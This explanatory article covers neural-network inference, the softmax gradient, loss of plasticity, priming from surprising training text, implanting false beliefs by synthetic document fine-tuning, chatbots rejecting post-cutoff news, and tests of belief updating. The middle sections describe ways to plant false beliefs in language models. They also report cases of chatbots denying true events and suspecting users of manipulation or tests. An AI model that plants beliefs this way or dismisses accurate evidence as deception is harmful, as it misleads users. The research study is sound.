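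In October 2026, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues measured how closely these networks follow the posterior in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* Earlier comparisons had mostly used small, simple problems. The researchers generated realistic artificial tables, labelled the rows with randomly drawn neural networks, and used 24 MCMC chains for each task as a reference. The prior-data fitted network did almost as well as MCMC. The remaining gap depended on which table sizes were common in training. The network was less accurate on small tables when training used all sizes equally often, which made small tables rare, and less accurate on large tables when small sizes were more common.

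They also split a network's total error on real data into parts:

error = coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real tasks that the prior could have produced. Coverage measures how far real tasks are from the closest ones the prior allows. Amortisation is the gap between the network and the exact posterior on tasks from the prior, and it is the only part that pretraining directly reduces. Context is the loss that even an exact Bayesian has after seeing only a limited number of examples. Transport accounts for real tasks being, on average, harder or easier for the network than tasks from the prior.

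The off-support part covers tasks the prior excludes and compares the network with the closest task the prior allows. It is negative when the network does better than that task, as the transformers trained on wide caps did. Hülskamp and colleagues say that nobody has measured the coverage, transport and off-support parts for prior-data fitted networks, so it is not known how often these networks benefit in this way on real tables.

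There is no MCMC reference for the large priors behind current networks, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks independently and measured how often they disagreed. Training on more artificial data sets reduced the ordinary statistical error 30- to 50-fold, but disagreement fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Over the larger training sets, the share of cases in which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the number of weights from 1.5 million to 9 million reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%.

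Both the gap from MCMC and the benefit of combining networks came mainly from a small share of the inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these inputs are probably rare under the prior. That would fit the tiny weight that cross-entropy training gives to rare inputs, but the evidence for this link is indirect.

Averaging the networks' predictions helps. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, their log losses average 0.65, while the log loss of their averaged prediction of 0.6 is 0.51. The averaged prediction can never have a higher log loss than the members do on average, whether or not the prior allows the task. In the experiments, ensembles of networks did better than their average member at every size.

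Disagreement among the networks was also greater on data sets outside the prior's support, so it can help a user detect unfamiliar data. But it can't expose an error that all the networks share, and the eight networks that exaggerated the sloped sine wave made similar mistakes.

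## Learning excluded facts and tasks by changing the weights

A network that can't learn a task from examples in its prompt may still learn it through further training, which changes its weights. A training step changes them most when the network had given the right answer almost no probability.

### How hard a surprise pushes

For a softmax with scores z and probabilities q, the log loss when answer y occurs is

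−log q_y = −z_y + log( sum over j of exp(z_j) )

and its gradient with respect to the score of any answer k is

q_k − t_k

where the target t_k is 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others. A training step moves each score against its gradient. It raises the score of the right answer in proportion to 1 − q_y and lowers the score of each wrong answer in proportion to the probability the network gave it. If the network was 99.9% sure of one wrong answer, that answer takes nearly all of the downward push.

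The upward push on the right answer depends on the choice of loss. With a squared error of (1 − q_y)², it would be 2 × q_y × (1 − q_y)².

| Probability of the right answer | Push under log loss | Push under squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1.00 | 0.000000002 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

A network trained on squared error would learn almost nothing from its worst mistakes.

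Even at full strength, the push may take many steps to move the score far enough. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a full-strength step raises the log odds of the right one by 1. Starting from a probability of one in a billion, the network passes 50% after 22 steps and needs about 100 more to reach 99%. A Bayesian learner whose observations each multiply the odds by 2.7 (also a rise of 1 in log odds) reaches even odds after 21 observations and 99% after another 5. The two move at the same pace while the right answer is improbable, but the network slows down as that answer becomes more probable.

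For a Bayesian, the strength of the evidence sets the size of each step. For a network, the learning rate and the network's internal activity also matter. Suppose the last layer computes a score as w·h, where h is a list of numbers summarising the input and w is the answer's weights. With learning rate η, one step on w changes the answer's score by

η × (1 − q_y) × (h·h) on the same input, and

η × (1 − q_y) × (h·h′) on another input, summarised by h′.

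If h has 1,000 entries of about size 1 and η is 0.01, a single step raises the score by 10, which multiplies the odds by at least 22,000. Three steps would raise the answer's probability from one in a billion to more than 99%. But the second formula shows that the same steps also make the answer more probable in any other context that overlaps with this one, even if it is wrong there.

### Networks that stop learning

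The gradient at the output also has to travel back through the network to reach the earlier weights. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes none of it back, so its incoming weights don't change, however surprising the data. This is one way a network could lose plasticity, meaning that its ability to fit new data declines after long training on earlier data. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what the network learned before.

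Ash and Adams described a related problem in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). Their training data arrived in chunks, as *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) explains. After each chunk, they compared a network trained from scratch on all the data so far with a "warm-started" one, which continued training from its existing weights. The warm-started network did significantly worse. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would reach the same posterior either way, because the order of the evidence doesn't matter.

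Ash and Adams's remedy, shrink and perturb, pulls the weights towards zero and adds some randomness:

new weights = λ × current weights + γ × fresh random weights

*When Does Re-initialization Work?* used λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, similar to the best values in the original experiments. Ash and Adams found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights throughout training, did not close the gap by itself.

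Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, relied too much on their early experience and ignored useful later evidence. These agents had the later evidence in their training data but failed to use it, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior avoids the actions that would prove it wrong. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved its performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved away from early overfitting as an explanation, towards measurable properties such as dead units, growing weights and a loss of variety in the network's internal features.

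Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the most systematic demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They paired 1,000 classes of photographs to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, with 250 passes through the set, and tested it on 200 new ones. They reset its output layer between tasks but kept all its other weights. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network had become worse at learning.

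The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Changing the learning rate, architecture or optimiser affected when the decline began, but accuracy dropped severely across a wide range of choices.

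Dohare and colleagues also trained a larger network on 100 classes of images, adding five classes at a time and continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. For each hidden unit, keep a running average of its usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
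2. Occasionally choose the least useful unit, ignoring any that are too new to judge. In the 100-class experiment, this happened about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.
3. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't immediately affect the network's predictions.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and gave the best results on the sequence of paired classes. Shrink and perturb also worked well on the pairs. L2 regularisation did too, and the network using it was still improving after 5,000 tasks. On the 100 classes, however, the standard system lost plasticity even though it included L2 regularisation. Keeping weights small seems to help, but it isn't always enough to prevent the loss.

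This can also happen when the data change gradually. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time. The environment stayed the same, but the data the robot learned from changed as its behaviour changed.

### Loss of plasticity in language models

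These experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and researchers have only recently tested whether language models trained on ordinary text have the same problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. The models learned from eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then started again with English. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

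At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese more easily after further cycles, presumably because knowing other languages helped. Eventually all of them learned it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

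T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the model begins to lose plasticity. Doubling the size of the model multiplies T by about 1.77, so larger models stay plastic longer, but not in proportion to their size. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

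They compare these predictions with a study of larger models by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. Springer and colleagues didn't find this decline in 7-billion-parameter models, which they tested only up to 3 trillion tokens.

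The match with the formula is encouraging but loose, because the two studies measured different things. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how quickly a model learned a new language, while Springer and colleagues mainly attribute their result to fragility. They found that adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models did more damage the longer a model had pretrained, and that fine-tuning likewise damaged more of what the model already knew. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage but can also limit how much the model learns.

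Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula predicts that the decline starts at about 10 trillion tokens for a model of that size. But this model is 25 times larger than any used to fit the formula, so the prediction is more a reason to test such models than evidence that they have lost plasticity. The measured effects were also small, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues say that differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid them.

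A steady mixture of all eight languages didn't prevent the decline in the three models tested on it, although one took longer to fall below its starting level (475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion). The cause is unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while the model's learning continued to get worse. Neither weight size nor unusual attention patterns were consistently associated with the decline.

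Restarting from random weights would restore plasticity, but it is a poor remedy for language models because it discards a lot of useful knowledge. In *FIRE* (2026), models pretrained for longer had higher error when training continued on new data, but completely reset models had even higher error. The paper recommends partial reinitialisation instead.

### How one strange sentence spreads

A network that has kept its plasticity can still learn too much from a surprising example. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts that ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". They trained a language model on one text at a time, including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches alongside other data.

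One text about hurricanes claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also began to describe polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

average over unrelated prompts of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before training)

The unrelated prompts were about the same general theme, such as colours. Priming was much weaker for prompts about a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

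The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the training text before training on that text. The keyword spread to other contexts when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and mostly didn't when it was higher. The pattern held for three families of models, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. It also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, so it can't just reflect some words being rarer. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even with 20 training steps between presentations.

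Sun and colleagues tested whether a keyword's low probability causes priming by rewriting 48 of the texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate statements that made the keyword less surprising. The models still learned the original claim, but priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in the other two. Rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability, but simply rephrasing the texts reduced priming less, which supports low probability as a cause.

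The softmax gradient may explain why more surprising words cause more priming. Raising a word's probability from one in 100,000 to near certainty takes a larger total change in its score than raising it from one in ten, and some of that change carries over to contexts with similar internal activity. If this were the whole explanation, priming should increase as the model memorises the text. It did in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. They also found, unexpectedly, that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming in PaLM-2 by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. When they put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

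### Implanting a false fact

A model may repeat a sentence from its training data without using the information in other contexts. To implant something closer to a belief, researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning. They describe a world in which a false claim is true, have a language model write thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) adapted a version that Rowan Wang and others developed earlier that year. For each claim, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

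They measure what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model should use the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The model should keep to the claim when told to reason from first principles, when asked to find errors in a text that asserts it, and when another model argues against it for four turns.
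- **Internal representation.** A simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity should classify the claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of four types:

| Type | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
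| Before the knowledge cutoff | A well-known golfer turned down a move to a new league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For the first three types, the fine-tuned model usually applied the claim in indirect tasks and defended it when challenged. Putting the claim in the prompt instead worked about as well on indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking longer barely changed its belief in the implanted claims.

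Belief in egregious claims was more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it. Models came to believe most claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but their belief in egregious claims kept growing with more documents. For one egregious claim, the belief rate was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents and 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

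Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted how well training would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation (r²) on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive.

This is compatible with the softmax gradient pushing hardest on the least probable answers, because the gradient acts on the words in the training documents. A document that states the inverse cube law can quickly make the word "cube" more probable in that sentence. It does much less to change the model's knowledge of planetary orbits, textbook problems and derivations, which imply an inverse square law and can affect its answers when someone tests the belief. Egregious claims are probably fragile because they conflict with so much else the model has learned. In a result that fits this explanation,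 Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents instead of paraphrases of a single description hardly changed answers to direct questions, but made the model apply the claim much more widely.

A stricter test of internal representation used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. The researchers trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, including implanted claims, and tested them on claims left out of the training. The classifiers detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have picked up traces of that style.

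Synthetic documents can also cause a spread similar to the one Sun and colleagues found. A model trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS brought up the drug when asked for help with a novel. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a special label that the model wasn't trained to predict.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the same four types of claim but trained one model to accept any claim placed in a labelled part of its prompt. On new claims of three types, including egregious ones, it reasoned about indirect consequences almost as well as models fine-tuned on each claim separately. On the fourth type, claims about events after the cutoff, it did worse than those models in every test. Its acceptance of egregious claims and claims about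 later events was also weak when a user pushed back, and the most egregious claims were hard to implant at all.

The weak results for later events seem to contradict Slocum and colleagues, who found such claims among the easiest to implant, but the two studies tested different kinds of claims. Most of Slocum and colleagues' false claims denied surprising events that had really happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the original model already found them plausible. Sutradhar and Roger included much stranger claims, such as the discovery of a new fundamental force in March 2026. They also counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as its source, and they attribute the weak results to the model doing this when it had no earlier knowledge of an event. In some of those failures, the model may therefore have correctly identified where the claim came from without rejecting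 it.

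## Language models that reject events after their knowledge cutoff

Chatbots have told users that well-documented recent events were false. The best-known cases are individual conversations from November 2025 to February 2026. With enough synthetic documents, researchers can also get a language model to make the opposite mistake and accept events that never happened.

### The documented cases

The day before Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025, as Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported. Its pretraining data went only up to 2024, and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model repeatedly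 dismissed his evidence and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that any such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The version of ChatGPT Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Both products could search the web, but neither answer reflected that day's news. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

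Three days later, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which she received in October 2025. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The model replied that she had not won it, and that he was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had indeed shared in 2024. Earp then pasted in a passage from the New York Times that mentioned her Nobel. The model replied that the newspaper was wrong, had perhaps confused the two prizes, and should print a correction. Neither reply, as Earp quotes them, cites a web page.

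A model can also retrieve accurate news but treat it as fictional. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. It searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its visible reasoning had treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. When the user asked about the leading language models, its reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, the user wanted predictions, or the question was a test. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but a lot of its reasoning was about the supposed hypothetical. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar reasoning during an editing task, in which the model treated a nonfiction newsletter about recent events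 in AI as fiction set in 2025.

These cases show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. People publish striking failures, and few would bother to report that a chatbot had accepted the date. Answers also vary between attempts, because chatbots usually generate words partly at random and companies change models and settings without notice. Republic World (2026, updated 5 January) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about Maduro's capture, and most answered accurately. The visible reasoning is also weak evidence of what produced an answer, since Google shows users a summary of it and even the full version might not reveal the cause.

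### Four explanations

The cases have at least four possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| The system failed to search | The error comes and goes between attempts, and disappears when the system searches |
| Developers trained the model to decline questions about recent events | The model replies "I don't know", not "That didn't happen" |
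| The model gives little probability to dates after its cutoff | The model doubts ordinary recent events as well as strange ones, and finding more news may not help |
| The model has learned to suspect tests and manipulation | Replies or reasoning mention tricks and tests, and strange claims arouse doubt even if they predate the cutoff |

A failure to search best explains the Maduro denials. On 5 January, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put Wired's question to ChatGPT again, and this time it searched and answered correctly. The Columbia Journalism Review argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably whether ChatGPT searched. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT's search settings in the meantime. Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots use an automated process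 to decide which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore gave it fewer computational resources.

But a lack of information doesn't by itself make a model deny an event. A model that hasn't searched could respond that it has no information about the event, or that its information may be out of date. Earp's ChatGPT could have treated the New York Times passage as evidence without searching, since he had put it in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro did search in February and still reasoned that the results were fictional.

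Training to decline is the explanation that fits the cases worst. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured how often models declined to answer 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The models could not search, and the prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. For each model, the researchers looked for dates at which accuracy dropped suddenly. These dates indicate where the model's training data thin out or end. The table shows the share of questions that four models declined before the first drop and after the last one.

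| Model | Declined before the first drop | Declined after the last drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.4% | 12.6% |

Across all the models with a detectable drop, the rate of declined answers after the last drop ranged from 13% for this Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many developers had therefore produced models that usually decline such questions, at least when the prompt invites them to. If ChatGPT had done this in January, it would have told Wired and Earp that it didn't know. A denial is closer to what happens when training a model to decline fails. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the date of George Foreman's death in March 2025, might reply that he is still alive. However, their questions mostly assumed that the event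 had happened, and they counted declined answers, not denials. The benchmark therefore can't show whether models that decline more often are less likely to deny events.

Models can be badly wrong about their own knowledge cutoffs. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as late 2023, about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, nearly three years before the date its developer states. A model that places its cutoff too early will probably also place the current date too early.

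### What year the model thinks it is

The third explanation has direct experimental support. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present or future verbs ("is", "are", "will"). A model's implicit present is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

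The researchers then tried to move the implicit present by stating a year in the prompt. A one-billion-parameter model they had trained with such prompts named the stated year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, the most successful of the larger models, named the right year every time and matched it in its verbs 53% of the time. A date in the prompt can therefore correct the year a model gives while leaving other predictions tied to its training data. However, these tests measured verb tense rather than judgments of news reports, and commercial chatbots may behave differently from these open models.

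Given the training loss, one would expect language models to reject events after their knowledge cutoff. All pretraining text dates from before the cutoff and every conversation with the released model takes place after it, so the current date is always out of distribution. Instructions added later have to make up for that.

A model that is wrong about the current date could judge an ordinary event to be nearly impossible. Suppose that a model thinks there is a 1% chance that Machado has won the Nobel since its training data ended, and that a passage like the one Earp pasted is a thousand times more likely to appear if she has won than if she hasn't. After reading the passage, the model should raise its probability to about 91%. But if it is nearly certain that the committee hasn't yet announced the 2025 winner, its prior may be one in a million, and the same passage raises it only to about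 one in a thousand. It would then seem more likely that a newspaper had confused two prizes. That explanation was unusually plausible in this case because Machado had won the Sakharov Prize.

### Suspicion of tests

This account explains why a model would doubt the news, but not why it would conclude that someone is testing it. To conclude that, the model must also consider the possibility of a test, and developers do test models on invented scenarios. If the model considers such a test more probable than the year being 2026, more articles won't change its conclusion, just as more correct predictions could not distinguish foresight from deception in the earlier example.

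If Gemini 3 Pro believed it was in a test, that would also explain why it still answered correctly. A model answering a hypothetical should treat the supplied facts as true, so it gives the same answer as a model that believes them. Armstrong's imagined agent similarly made normal forecasts while holding a false belief. The difference between assuming the facts and believing them might matter for an instruction such as "email this person if the report is true", where a model that thinks the report is fictional could act wrongly.

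It is harder to establish whether training taught these models to be suspicious. Some users think the cause may be training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This is plausible but untested. The accusations against Karpathy fit both learned suspicion and a mistake about the date, since a model that treats 2024 as the present would naturally reject evidence of 2025 as fake. One could test the two explanations with strange but true events from well before the cutoff, described in text the model had not seen. A model that is wrong only about the date should accept them, so rejecting them would suggest learned suspicion. The explanations given in the Maduro replies, sensational headlines and misinformation, are also ambiguous. They could reflect training to resist false claims or just be a plausible way to complete a denial.

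The most likely explanation is that these causes act together. A model that is wrong about the current date judges recent events improbable, and its suspicion leads it to explain reports of them as invented. Searching usually provides enough evidence to correct the model's answer, even when its reasoning still treats that evidence as invented.

### The risk of believing too easily

Making chatbots more willing to accept surprising claims would also make them more likely to accept false ones, which users and websites sometimes supply. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. On ordinary questions, the best systems were right more than 90% of the time. For four days, the researchers also planted one false detail, such as a wrong attribution, in each question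 about the US and Canada. The four leading models tested this way had scored between 88% and 96% without the false detail. With it, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

Models often noticed a planted false detail but still answered the question incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of these details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered the most questions correctly because its searches often found the true facts.

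Trusting established newspapers isn't a complete solution either. In June 2025, chatbots repeated a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, traced the problem partly to search results filled with reports from reputable outlets, including Britain's Telegraph. A model that trusted such newspapers would have been right about Machado but wrong about the plane. Searching can reduce both kinds of error, but only if it finds reports that don't all depend on the same source.

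### Current models

By the second half of 2026, models in tests were more likely to give an outdated answer than an emphatic denial. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of open-weight models. They used 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. Every prompt stated the date, 8 August 2026. In one task, the models judged whether a claim containing either the old or the new value was accurate, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

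| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with its own web search | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% |

The percentages leave out responses stating that the model couldn't verify the claim. The open-weight models used a fixed list of ten search results per fact, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Luna's.

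Luna searched every time it could, so its errors did not come from a failure to search, which best explains the Maduro denials. But it opened a page in only 46.4% of cases and otherwise relied on the short extracts in the search results. When Walters and colleagues asked it whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened no pages, and said that he was, although that had been out of date for five months.

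With the fixed lists, answers based only on extracts were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Differences between models may explain some of this gap, because gemma-4-31b and qwen3-8b relied on extracts most and were also the least accurate on the claims. A more controlled comparison used 50 claims that gave an athlete's former club. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of these when it had to find the evidence itself, and none when the researchers put the right page in the prompt. Qwen3-8b accepted 16 without the page and still accepted 8 with it.

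For the remaining failures, the researchers estimated which club the network favoured at each layer. In qwen3-8b, the new club was ahead in some of the later layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. In gemma-4-31b, the old club took the lead first and kept it. These estimates describe the failures but don't show what caused them.

Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal comparison of three chatbots in autumn 2026, found the same kind of error. Even with search on, Claude, in a version the article calls 4.6, named the iPhone 17 as the newest model after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. ChatGPT answered all five questions correctly, and all three chatbots correctly named the winner of that summer's World Cup. None of the questions included a claim that a surprising event had happened, so the chatbots had little opportunity to deny one.

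The claims about changed facts gave models a chance to reject true updates, and Luna's high score means that it rarely did. However, a footballer's transfer is much less surprising than the capture of a president. The required answer format may also have helped, since it reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose when Luna had no search. Luna might therefore do worse in ordinary conversation, especially when the news is as strange as it was in January.

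## How far language models move when evidence contradicts them

The chatbot that denied Machado's Nobel Prize gave no probability for the prize before it saw the newspaper passage, so nobody can calculate how much the passage should have changed that probability. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording a model's belief before and after it reasons or sees evidence, over many questions. They then check whether the changes follow patterns that Bayesian updating would not produce, whatever the prior.

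### Testing updates without knowing the prior

A Bayesian learner can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. Let H be a hypothesis and e each possible result of the next observation. The posterior that the learner expects to have is

sum over e of P(e) × P(H | e) = sum over e of P(H and e) = P(H)

which is the prior. This is the martingale property. In the bag example, a learner that has drawn one red ball is 75% confident in A. It gives another red ball a probability of 5/8, and that would raise its confidence to 90%. A white ball would lower it to 50%. The average is 5/8 × 90% + 3/8 × 50% = 75%. A learner that expected to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

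Suppose a learner is 80% confident in a claim and runs a test that gives a favourable result 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The learner should expect a favourable result with probability 56%.

| Learner | After a favourable result | After an unfavourable result | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | 85.7% | 72.7% | 80.0% |
| Ignores results against its view | 85.7% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
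| Counts each result three times | 93.1% | 54.2% | 76.0% |
| Never updates | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The learner that ignores contrary results becomes entrenched, drifting further towards what it already believed. The learner that counts each result three times overreacts. Its belief has more room to fall than to rise, so on average it drifts back towards the middle. For learners that start at 20%, the directions are reversed.

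He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement by fitting a straight line to a model's beliefs over many questions:

change in belief = M × belief before + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is zero for a Bayesian. In the example, where learners start at 80% and 20%, it is about +0.11 if they ignore contrary results and −0.13 if they count each result three times.

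A learner that never updates also scores zero, as does a Bayesian whose prior is exactly zero, so the score can't detect complete lock-in. A bad prior can also look like bad updating in the score, because the expected posterior equals the prior only if the learner's probabilities for the evidence are right. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each claim in a set of which 70% are true, and 10% to each claim in a set of which 30% are true. If it then learns whether each claim is true and updates by Bayes' rule, its average belief falls from 90% to 70% in the first set and rises from 10% to 30% in the second. Its score is −0.5, which looks like a severe overreaction.

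### Entrenchment during reasoning

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept particular papers. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed in the resulting text on a scale from 0 to 1.

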